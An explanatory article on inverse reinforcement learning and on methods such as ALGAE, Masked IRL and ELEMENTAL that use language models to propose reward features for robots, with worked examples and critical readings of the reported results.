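# Using language models to propose reward features for reinforcement learning

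## Rewards, features and learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase the total. Writing a good reward function is hard for most tasks. A large language model can help by reading a description of the task and proposing quantities that the reward should measure. Researchers then test these proposals against an expert's demonstrations or the behaviour of an agent trained on the reward.

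Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop in the way, and its reward depends only on the distance to the goal. The state is the computer's record of the scene at one instant. A simulated version of this task in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 97 numbers per state, covering the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the arm's next movement from the state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a rollout, which is a trajectory of 21 states in that simulation. Under this reward, the best rollout goes straight over the laptop because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

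The usual way to write a richer reward is as a weighted sum:

R(s) = θ·φ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a reward feature, a quantity computed from the state s, and each θ is its weight. *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) defines the laptop feature as 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero if that distance is more than 0.3 metres. A feature total is the sum of a feature's values along a trajectory. The trajectory's reward is the sum of its feature totals, each multiplied by its weight.

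In an invented example, the goal is one metre away and the laptop is halfway along the straight path to it. Over 21 evenly spaced states, the straight path has a goal-distance total of 10.5 and a laptop total of 1.8. A detour has totals of 11.5 and 0. With a weight of −1 on goal distance and no laptop feature, the straight path has the higher reward, at −10.5 against −11.5 for the detour. Adding the laptop feature with a weight of −1 lowers the straight path's reward to −12.3, so the detour's is higher. With a laptop weight of −0.5, the straight path's reward is −11.4, slightly higher than the detour's.

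The designer separately chooses the features φ, which determine what quantities can affect the reward, and the weights θ, which determine how much each quantity counts and in which direction. Omitting a feature leads to the same behaviour as giving it zero weight, but adjusting the weights can fix only the zero weight.

### From demonstrations to weights

People find weights hard to write down even when they can list the features. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, which involves balancing speed, following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Demonstrating good driving is much easier. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain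 such demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng's method looks for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. The difference in reward between two policies is then the weighted sum of the differences in their feature totals, so if the totals nearly agree, the rewards nearly agree under any weights of bounded size, including the unknown true weights. The learner can therefore perform almost as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward. This guarantee weakens as the part of the true reward that the features cannot express gets larger.

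Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same feature totals, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the choice by taking the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that still matches the demonstrations, so that the model prefers no path for any reason other than its features. In an environment where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

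P(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

where φ(τ) stands for the feature totals of trajectory τ, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The expert is allowed to make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones.

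Fitting the weights means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The log-probability of a demonstration is θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ). Differentiating the first term by θ gives the demonstration's feature totals, and differentiating log Z(θ) gives the feature totals that the model expects on average. The gradient is therefore

average feature totals in the demonstrations − average feature totals under the current policy

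This is much like how a sensible person would adjust the weights by hand. If the policy spends more time near the laptop than the expert does, the laptop's entry in the gradient is negative, and its weight goes down. If the expert keeps the cup more upright than the policy does, the weight on uprightness goes up. When the policy's feature totals match the expert's, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

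In the example above, suppose that only the two paths exist, both weights are −1, and the person takes the detour nine times in ten. The model gives the straight path a probability of 0.31, so its expected laptop total is 0.56, while the demonstrations average 0.18. The gradient for the laptop weight is 0.18 − 0.56 = −0.38, so the weight falls. If the goal weight stays fixed, the laptop weight settles near −1.8, where the model also takes the straight path one time in ten.

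The second half of the gradient takes the most computation, because every change of weights changes the policy and the term must be estimated again. Ziebart and colleagues approximate it on a road map, passing backwards and then forwards through the road network for a large fixed number of steps to estimate how often the model's routes include each road segment. A robot arm has too many possible trajectories for that, so Bobu and colleagues sample trajectories under the current reward and average their features.

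Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles of each road type and number of hard left turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route and 75.3% to 77.7% for earlier IRL methods. The gain was modest, and the features came ready-made from a road database, while no such database exists for objects such as coffee and laptops.

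### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

The demonstrations in the two-path example don't determine a unique pair of weights. Holding the goal weight at −1 gave a laptop weight of about −1.8, but a goal weight of 0 with a laptop weight of −1.2 fits exactly as well, and so does −3 with −2.9. Under all three rewards, the arm goes round the laptop nine times in ten. But if the furniture were moved so that the detour added 3 to the goal-distance total instead of 1, the arm would take the detour a little over half the time under the first reward, still nine times in ten under the second, and almost never under the third.

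Researchers have known since the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning that many different rewards can make the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ziebart and colleagues point out that one of these rewards is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. More data of the same kind does not always help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that, under a standard smoothing assumption about the expert's choices, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine it. In practice, such demonstrations are hard to get because people rarely change the environment to teach a robot.

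A demonstration can be ambiguous about which features matter as well as how much each one counts. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a single demonstration with a mug in which the robot arm curves away from a laptop and towards a person. The person may want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near them, do both, or just move in curves.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that someone guiding the arm may concentrate on keeping the cup level and pass the laptop at varying distances, while still caring about the laptop. They model this by multiplying each feature's weight by a number for how much attention the demonstrator paid to that feature. When attention is zero, the weight drops out of the formula, and the demonstrations look the same whether the person didn't care about the feature or was busy with something else.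 Their robot therefore finds the features that vary most across demonstrations and asks about them. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature before asking for more demonstrations. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked without naming anything, and by 0.016 when it first showed people its current behaviour. These effects are small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

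### Finding features before language models

Everything so far assumes that the laptop feature is on the list. Without it, the only feature left is distance to the goal. If the person still goes round the laptop nine times in ten, the demonstrations have a higher total distance than the policy does, so the gradient raises the goal weight from −1 to about +2.2. The fitted reward then reproduces the demonstrations exactly, but it rewards the arm for staying away from its goal.

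Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter, and that defining even one complex feature can take long trial and error. Their earlier conference paper, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), starts from the case where a person corrects a robot and no weighting of the hand-written features can explain the correction.

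An alternative, called deep IRL, is to drop the list of features and train a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state. The network has to learn both the features and how to combine them, and a flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in a huge number of ways, most of which fail when the laptop moves. Bobu and colleagues compared this approach with their own on a real robot arm, using a raw state of 27 numbers. They gave the network the features that the robot already knew, plus demonstrations chosen to be informative. They measured its error against the ground-truth reward, which is the reward that the experimenters treat as correct. With up to ten demonstrations, the error did not decline steadily as data grew. Hundreds of demonstrations might have fixed this, but people would have had to provide them.

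Another way is to build features automatically out of simpler parts. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a large collection of component features and join the relevant ones with a logical "and". In a simulated highway task, a useful combination might be "driving fast and close to a police car". On a new stretch of highway, their method chose a different action from the expert 22.9% of the time, against 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method. The methods differed more in average speed. The expert averaged 2.41 on the simulator's scale and the new method 2.31, while Abbeel and Ng's method averaged 1.05, about the same as a random policy. Levine and colleagues attribute the linear methods' poor results to irrelevant features, which is a reason not to simply list every feature anyone can think of.

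They also ran a competing method that builds features, and started it with speed, a feature already known to matter. It matched the expert's average speed to two decimal places but sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a probability distribution over such combinations that favours those with few parts. In a grid world whose true reward depended on being near one colour of object and near or far from another, their method produced four features that people can read, while that of Levine and colleagues produced 21. Both methods need an expert to supply the parts. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki avoid this by taking polynomials of the state variables as candidates and selecting among them. The candidates can then be generated automatically, but they need not correspond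 to anything a person would name.

Bobu and colleagues ask the person instead. To teach the laptop feature, someone repeatedly places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away in different directions. The feature should only decrease along each of these feature traces, so a trace with 31 states yields 465 pairs in which one state is labeled as having more of the feature than the other. A small network learns the feature from these pairs, so the person never has to assign it a numerical value. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features, but a feature about passing between two objects needed more. Twelve people with technical backgrounds, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, taught features much closer to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built this way beat deep IRL when the robot was missing only one feature, but the results were less clear when novices had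 taught all the features from scratch. The method also needs someone to teach each feature and, when the robot starts with none, to think of each one.

### What a language model adds

A person who watches the arm swing round the laptop thinks of spilled coffee, without considering every polynomial of 97 numbers. Peng and colleagues propose that a language model, trained on a vast amount of human writing, can make the same sort of guess and also write the code that computes the feature. The model provides a statistical prior, which makes the features people usually care about likelier than others before anyone looks at the data. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take instructions in words, also lists bringing in common-sense knowledge among the main advantages of language.

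To test such a prior, Hwang and colleagues had a language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark which of the 19 numbers in the state matter, without proposing new features. Training then penalises a reward network for responding to the other numbers. In simulation, this method matched a network given the instruction but not these marks, while using up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

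The prior makes mistakes, too. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers that the model marked as relevant were not, and with vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half were not. When Hwang and colleagues deleted everything the model had marked as irrelevant, the learned reward was poor, because a wrong mark permanently removed information. Penalising the network instead, which allows the demonstrations to override the model's marks, worked much better.

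A feature proposed by a language model therefore needs a test that does not depend on the model's own judgment. One test is to add the feature, refit the weights, and check whether the new reward leads to trajectories closer to the expert's demonstrations. Because of the ambiguity described above, a spurious feature, one that merely correlates with good behaviour in the demonstrations, can pass this test. The other test is to train a policy on the proposed reward and examine its rollouts. This can expose reward hacking, where the policy earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend, but someone still has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Where a task has its own measure of success, some methods let the model write the whole reward as code and keep whichever version scores best. That measure can also miss bad behaviour. For example, if success at carrying coffee past a laptop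 means only that the cup arrives, a path straight over the keyboard counts as a success.

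## Asking a model what a demonstration shows that the reward leaves out

If a robot arm carries coffee straight over a laptop and a person carries it around, an observer can tell what the robot got wrong. Peng and colleagues' method, ALGAE (Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations), uses a language model to make this comparison. ALGAE computes the trajectory the robot would follow under its current reward, and the model compares it with the demonstration. The model then names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot refits its reward weights with the new feature included, and the cycle repeats until its behaviour is close enough to the person's.

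In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues ask a model the opposite question, namely which parts of the state the reward should ignore.

### One round of ALGAE on the coffee task

Here the reward in the two-path example contains only distance to the goal, with a weight of −1. The robot first computes its best trajectory under that reward, which is the straight path over the laptop. The person's demonstration takes the detour.

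The prompt for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains the demonstration, labeled as correct, and the robot's trajectory, labeled as incorrect. In the simulated arm task, the two trajectories total about 4,000 numbers. The prompt also includes a description of the scene, the code that produces each state, and the names of the features already in the reward. The model must reason step by step about how the arm moves relative to the objects, then propose exactly one feature missing from the list that code can compute from the robot's position.

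Peng and colleagues put the robot's trajectory in the prompt, rather than its reward weights, because a language model can interpret the trajectory more easily. For example, the trajectory can show that the robot's path crosses the laptop's coordinates, which can't be inferred from a weight of −1 on goal distance.

Suppose the model answers "how close the hand is to the laptop horizontally" and, in response to a second prompt, writes a function that computes this from the raw state. Say this function is the laptop feature from before, which is zero beyond 0.3 metres and grows as the hand comes closer than that. The robot adds it to its list of features and refits the weights by IRL. If the person takes the detour nine times in ten and the goal weight stays at −1, the laptop weight settles near −1.8, as before. The reward is now −13.7 for the straight path and −11.5 for the detour, so the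 robot's best trajectory is the detour. The loop ends because this matches the demonstration.

If the robot went round the laptop but tilted the cup, the next prompt would show that tilted trajectory as the incorrect one. Since both trajectories would now avoid the laptop, the model would only have to explain the remaining difference. This is the main advantage of comparing the demonstration with the robot's own trajectory. It also lets the robot add features one at a time and stop early. Peng and colleagues want to avoid a reward with many irrelevant features because each is another way to fit a few demonstrations by accident.

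In formal terms, ALGAE looks for the features φ and weights θ that are jointly most probable given a demonstration τ. It alternates between two steps:

φₖ₊₁ = the φ that maximises p(φ | θₖ, τ)

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that maximises p(τ | φₖ₊₁, θ)

The second line is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The first can't be maximised directly, because nobody can write down a probability for every feature a person might care about, so ALGAE uses a single answer sampled from the language model instead. That answer can be wrong. ALGAE never removes a feature, but IRL can shrink its weight.

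A wrong guess can also end the loop. Suppose the detour passes closer to a person sitting at the table, and the model proposes distance to that person as the missing feature. If this distance totals 12 on the straight path and 10 on the detour, IRL fits a weight of about −1.6, and the robot takes the detour, matching the demonstration exactly. But the learned reward favors staying near the person and doesn't depend on the laptop. The mistake affects the robot's path only if the laptop or the person moves.

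### How well it recovered hidden preferences

Peng and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake by changing the scene after training. They used three small grid worlds and a simulated seven-joint arm, and in the main experiment they left one preference out of the robot's reward at a time. In the five-by-five grids, an agent walks to a goal and should avoid a stove, avoid lava, or visit some water. The grids also contain irrelevant objects, such as a ball. The arm carries a coffee cup and should keep it away from the laptop, close to the table, upright, or away from a person. To change the scene, the experimenters moved either the goal or the object that mattered. They scored the robot's trajectory by the ground-truth reward, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible trajectory and 1 the best.

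Two of the comparison methods use the same language model without showing it any trajectory. In one, the model reads a description of the task and scene and proposes all the features it considers relevant at once. In the other, it also proposes the weights, so the reward does not depend on the demonstrations. A third method learns a reward from the raw state without a language model, and a fourth picks a trajectory at random. Each cell below gives the score after the goal moved, then the score after the object moved.

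| Hidden preference | ALGAE | All features at once | Features and weights | Raw state | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: avoid stove | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.49 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Grid: avoid lava | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Grid: visit water | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Arm: laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.38 |
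| Arm: table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Arm: upright cup | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| Arm: human | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

ALGAE solved the grids almost perfectly and did well on the arm's laptop preference, where its lead over the prompting-only methods was largest. On the other arm preferences it scored between 0.53 and 0.73, so even when only one feature was missing, the robot's trajectory was often far from the best one.

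The raw-state method averaged 0.37 over the eight arm tests, the same as choosing at random. The features-and-weights method, which learned nothing from the demonstrations, beat it in every row. With this little data, the model's common sense alone was more useful than the demonstrations alone.

Peng and colleagues inspected the rewards that the model proposed without seeing trajectories and found many irrelevant features. On the arm, when the model proposed all the features at once, fitting their weights to the demonstrations gave an average score of 0.53, while letting the model guess the weights gave 0.58. The irrelevant features would also help explain this odd result, because a few demonstrations can't determine the weights of a long list of features, and the fitting may have done more harm than good. In the grids, fitting scored higher, at 0.84 against 0.79.

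Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beats the comparison methods on every feature, but their results for the human preference are an exception. The features-and-weights method scored 0.67 against ALGAE's 0.66 when the goal moved, and both scored 0.53 when the person moved. ALGAE's lead on the table preference is uncertain. It scored 0.68 with a standard error of 0.12, and the next best method scored 0.51 with a standard error of 0.16, each from only three random seeds.

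The experiments also don't show that comparing trajectories caused the gains. Unlike the prompting-only methods, ALGAE shows its model the two trajectories and makes it name one feature at a time. Exactly one feature was missing in the main tests, so a method that asks for one feature was already asking for the right number. A fairer control would have been to ask the model for its single best guess without showing it any trajectory.

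The prompt for the arm also gives the model hints that cover all four hidden preferences. It lists the laptop, the person and the tabletop as the things in the scene, tells the model that the cup could slip, and suggests thinking about the robot's orientation. Choosing among these hints is easier than finding the one thing that matters in a real kitchen, where there might be hundreds of candidates.

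Peng and colleagues also removed features in pairs. In one grid they removed the water and a dinosaur, and in the arm task the laptop and the cup's orientation. ALGAE's score rose with each round as it recovered the missing features, while the prompting-only methods could not improve after their first answer.

They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person steered it by remote control to give three demonstrations of each of three tasks. The robot had to stand in the right place to pick up a watering can, hold the can at the right height above a plant pot, and carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. Spot's cameras supplied the names and positions of nearby objects. Each trajectory had only five states of ten numbers. ALGAE again did better than the features-and-weights method, by a wider margin than in simulation. Peng and colleagues attributed this to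 clutter, since without trajectories the model added the robot's position relative to every object in the room. They let the robot choose only among poses in safe zones, so the test could not show how badly it might behave with a wrong reward.

### Deciding when the robot has learned enough

ALGAE needs a rule for deciding when the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration. Two trajectories of 2,037 numbers will never be identical, and most of the differences, such as a slightly bent elbow, don't matter. In the simulations, Peng and colleagues measured the distance between the trajectories using the ground-truth features and stopped when it fell below a threshold. This measure included the distance to the laptop but not elbow angles, because the experimenters had already listed what matters.

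A real user's robot has no such list, and if it had one, it would not need a language model to find the missing feature. In these experiments, the language model was not given the list, but the robot used it to decide whether to request another feature. This kept ALGAE from stopping too early or adding irrelevant features. The one-shot methods had no similar help, which may explain some of ALGAE's lead. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

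The robot can't identify the missing feature by comparing trajectories on the features it already has, because the missing one isn't among them. Comparing raw states doesn't work either, because it gives the bent elbow as much weight as the laptop.

Peng and colleagues say that ideally a person would watch the robot and judge whether it is doing the right thing, but people can be fooled too. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives an example in which a robot arm carries coffee and a phone lies against a laptop. The robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone. Any path that avoids one also avoids the other, so the user sees nothing to correct. The next day the laptop is gone, and the arm carries the coffee over the phone.

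Another option is to check whether any setting of the weights makes sense of what the person did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a number β to the usual model of the demonstrator:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(τ))

A large β means the person nearly always picks the trajectory with the highest reward, and a β of zero means they act at random. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL fixes β at 1, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights. If β is low whatever the weights are, the person's behaviour looks random given the features the robot has, so a feature is probably missing.

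The same idea works when a person pushes the arm instead of giving a full demonstration. The robot compares the actual push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose someone shoves the arm sideways, away from the laptop, which also lengthens the route to the goal a little. A much lighter push could have lengthened the route just as much, so the person probably wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues, in their later work on teaching features by hand, use a threshold on β to decide, without ground-truth features, when the robot should ask the person for a new feature.

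This test can fail in the other direction. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a person may want something the robot has no feature for while the known features still explain the behaviour fairly well, and the robot then mistakes the missing feature for noise. In the two-path example, with only goal distance available, a positive weight reproduces the detours perfectly, so β would not reveal the missing feature. Each round of ALGAE would also make the test a little weaker, because a longer list of features can explain more kinds of behaviour. More varied demonstrations would help, since a wrong explanation that fits one scene is less likely to fit ten.

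What the person chose to show also limits ALGAE. If the demonstrator was concentrating on keeping the cup level and happened to pass right over the laptop, as in the situation Merker and colleagues describe, both trajectories in the prompt cross the laptop and the model has nothing to explain.

### Other comparisons that reveal what a person wants

ALGAE compares the demonstration with what the robot currently does, so the comparison changes every round. A simpler choice is a fixed reference such as the shortest path. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a language model several demonstrations alongside shortest-path trajectories through the same scenes, and asks for the general intention behind the difference rather than one feature. If the demonstrations show a cup being kept away from a laptop, a good answer would be something like "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics",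 which also covers a phone or a camera.

Their robot keeps the reward it learned in training and uses the stated intention to interpret new objects. If it learned to pack a paintbrush and the intention is "pack art supplies", a second query to the model returns the judgement that modelling clay should count as a paintbrush and a toothbrush should not. The reward function then treats the clay as a paintbrush.

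Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects new to the robot. They measured how often the reward picked whichever of two trajectories the simulated person preferred. The method did 20% better than the next best alternative on the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better on the two easier ones. One alternative used the same language model to match objects but left out the inferred intention. It did worse on all four tasks, which is good evidence that comparing trajectories added something beyond the model's general knowledge of objects. ALGAE's experiments lack such a control. However, the model sometimes stated the intention too broadly or too narrowly, and the robot could not detect this. The objects also came with written descriptions, which a robot in a home would have to produce from its cameras.

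A third possibility is to compare the same person's behaviour in different scenes. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of scenes in which someone performs the same instruction differently. A person told to throw away a can might walk straight to the bin in one room and take a longer route in another. The language model is given a description of each room and told that the behaviour changed, but it doesn't see the trajectories. If only the second room contains a laptop and a drill, the model can guess that the person avoids electronics. It lists several possible preferences with a probability for each, and if none is clearly the most likely, the robot asks the person.

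That method uses the answer to decide which objects the robot should consider when it imitates the person, and removes the rest from the robot's view of the scene. It doesn't build a reward function. Masked IRL applies the same kind of filtering to reward learning, but filters less strictly.

### Masked IRL: asking what does not matter

Hwang and colleagues start from a neural network that computes the reward directly from the state, so nobody has to list features. The state in their coffee task has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. The network also takes an instruction in plain language, so one network can serve many preferences. They train it by maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations paired with instructions.

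Such a network easily learns coincidental patterns in the data. If the demonstrations for "Stay away from the laptop" also happened to stay away from the person, the network may learn to penalise being near the person as well as the laptop.

To prevent this, a language model (again GPT-4o) takes the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and returns a relevance mask, a list of 19 ones and zeros. For the laptop instruction, the right mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros for the person, the table and the hand's rotation. The prompt includes some guidance on geometry, for example that distance to a bulky object like a person usually means horizontal distance.

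Training then adds a penalty whenever the reward depends on a number that the mask marks as irrelevant:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s with number j shifted) − r(s) |

Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, r is the reward the network computes under the given instruction, and the shift is a random amount between 0 and 1. Suppose shifting one of the person's coordinates changes the reward by 0.4. The mask has a zero there, so 1 − mⱼ is 1 and the penalty is 0.4. If the mask had a one there, the penalty would be zero however much the reward changed. The full loss is the usual IRL loss plus λ·L_mask, where λ is the weight on the mask penalty. Hwang and colleagues used a λ of 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

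Deletion, which sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero before they reach the network, is less robust to a wrong mask. If the model marks one of the laptop's coordinates as irrelevant, the network can't learn the laptop's position along that axis, however many demonstrations it gets. With the penalty, the network can still use the coordinate if doing so improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty. The network also trains on other instructions, whose masks may have marked the same coordinate correctly.

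The opposite mistake, marking an irrelevant number as relevant, does less damage in either version. It leaves the network unprotected against that one number, which is no worse than having no mask.

### How much the masks helped

For the simulated experiments, Hwang and colleagues built preferences from five quantities: the cup's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the cup is upright. Each simulated person wants more of a quantity, wants less of it, or doesn't care. Excluding the case where the person cares about none of them, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The researchers trained the network on 40 of these and then fine-tuned it on 30 others. They tested it on pairs of unseen trajectories with the objects in new places, and counted how often it ranked the trajectory with the higher ground-truth reward above the other.

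They compared the penalty with deletion and with a network that takes the instruction as an input. They tested the first two methods, which use masks, with both the language model's masks and perfect ones from the ground truth. This separates the value of masking from the quality of the model's answers, so the comparison is more informative than those in the ALGAE experiments.

With perfect masks, the penalty and deletion both beat the network without masks. With the language model's masks, deletion did poorly, and the gap grew with more demonstrations. The penalty still matched the network without masks or beat it by up to 15%, whether the simulated people cared about one quantity or all five. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than the network without masks, while deletion needed up to 33% more than Masked IRL.

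These savings apply to Masked IRL, which needs much more data than ALGAE. Training it on 40 preferences with ten demonstrations each takes 400 demonstrations, while Spot learned each task from three with ALGAE. In return, one network can follow instructions that were not in its training data, without a new feature search for each user. Nobody has compared the two methods directly. ALGAE produces a short list of named features that a person can read and check, while Masked IRL produces a neural network.

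### Making sense of "stay away"

People often give incomplete instructions. Hwang and colleagues tested some that omit the object, such as "Stay away", and others that give only the object, such as "Table". A mask based on "Stay away" has to cover everything the robot might stay away from.

The demonstration can clarify a vague instruction. A language model (GPT-5 for this step) receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same start and end points. It has to explain how the demonstration differs from the shortest path in terms of the table, the laptop or the person. If the arm passes much higher above the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". If the arm avoids two objects, the model returns two instructions and the network trains on both. The clarified instruction then goes to the model that writes the mask.

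The demonstration and the instruction each resolve ambiguity in the other. A path that curves away from the laptop and towards the person fits at least two wishes, to avoid the laptop or to approach the person, and the words "stay away" rule out the second. Unlike in ALGAE, the reference is always the shortest path, so the model receives every difference between that path and the demonstration at once.

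Each of the six preferences tested was to be near or far from one of three objects. The model gave 1.12 answers on average, and the correct instruction was among them 76.4% of the time. That is clearly better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when only the object is given, but the model still missed the correct instruction nearly a quarter of the time in a scene with three objects.

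Hwang and colleagues then checked the masks against the truth:

| Instruction given to the model | Share of marked numbers that really matter | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Clarifying the vague instructions removed many false marks but left slightly more of the relevant numbers unmarked, presumably because when the model confidently guesses the wrong object, it leaves out the right one.

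Hwang and colleagues think deletion failed because wrong masks removed information the network needed. This is plausible, but the published accuracy figures don't confirm it. In the first row, the model marked every relevant number when given clear instructions, so deletion would have removed nothing important. But these figures come from the six simple preferences, and the experiment in which deletion failed used instructions that combine up to five quantities. The masks there may well have been worse.

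Clarified instructions improved all three methods on preferences that the network had not seen in training. Masked IRL with clarified instructions did best, with a win rate 21.4% higher than that of the network without masks trained on the vague instructions. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run. They could identify that run only because they had the right answers to check against, which a robot in someone's home would not have.

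Finally, two experts guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded trajectories and measured how far the pick fell short of the true best. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than for the network without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. Despite the model's mistakes, its masks therefore gave most of the benefit of perfect ones. However, the researchers had assigned the demonstrators their preferences, so the test did not include people whose wishes the model might not predict.

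## Fitting weights to demonstrations and revising features that do not match

ALGAE starts from a nearly complete reward and prompts for one missing feature at a time. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) starts with no features. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, writes a whole set at once, and IRL then sets the weights from demonstrations. If the trained policy's feature totals still differ from those of the demonstrations, the VLM gets both sets of totals and rewrites the features.

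Chen and colleagues divide the work this way because they think language models are good at naming what matters in a task but poor at numerical trade-offs. GPT-4o, the model in most of their experiments, can propose that a running robot should be fast and upright, but it has no good way to determine how much speed is worth a given amount of leaning. Demonstrations contain some evidence about that trade-off.

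### Writing the feature function

The first prompt contains the code that produces the state, a description of the task, and a picture of a demonstration. For walking and running robots, the picture superimposes several moments of the motion, with shading to show their order. Superimposed images of a robot arm would cover each other, so for arm tasks the model gets four separate frames chosen by robotics experts. For opening a cabinet, the frames show the starting position, the hand reaching the handle, the door opening, and the open cabinet.

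The model returns a Python function that takes the state and outputs one named number per feature. The prompt specifies that the reward will be a weighted sum of these numbers, so anything more complicated has to happen inside a feature. For example, a weight on sideways velocity can't penalise drifting both left and right, because one is negative and the other positive, but a weight on its absolute value can. About 80% of the functions ran without errors in the first round. When one fails, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries.

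### One weight update

With n features, every weight starts at 1/n. The learner trains a policy on this reward for 500 steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then runs the policy, compares its feature totals with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights. Training continues from the same policy under the new weights, and the cycle runs five times. Each adjustment has four steps:

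g = demonstration totals − policy totals

g′ = g / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

θ ← θ + α·g′

θ ← θ / (|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|)

The first line is the earlier IRL gradient, with the partly trained policy in place of the exact maximum-entropy distribution. The second and fourth lines are normalisation steps, and α is the step size.

A hypothetical running robot has two features, forward speed and bounce, each with a weight of 0.5. The demonstrations total 10 for speed and 2 for bounce, while the policy totals 12 and 6. The gradient is (−2, −4), which normalises to (−1/3, −2/3). With a step size of 0.3, the weights become (0.4, 0.3), and dividing by their sum of 0.7 gives (0.57, 0.43).

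Before the update, a unit of bounce added as much reward as a unit of speed, and the policy bounced three times as much as the demonstrator. Now a unit of bounce adds three quarters as much, so the next 500 steps of training should shift the policy away from bouncing. The weight on bounce is still positive, but it would turn negative at the fourth update if the totals stayed the same.

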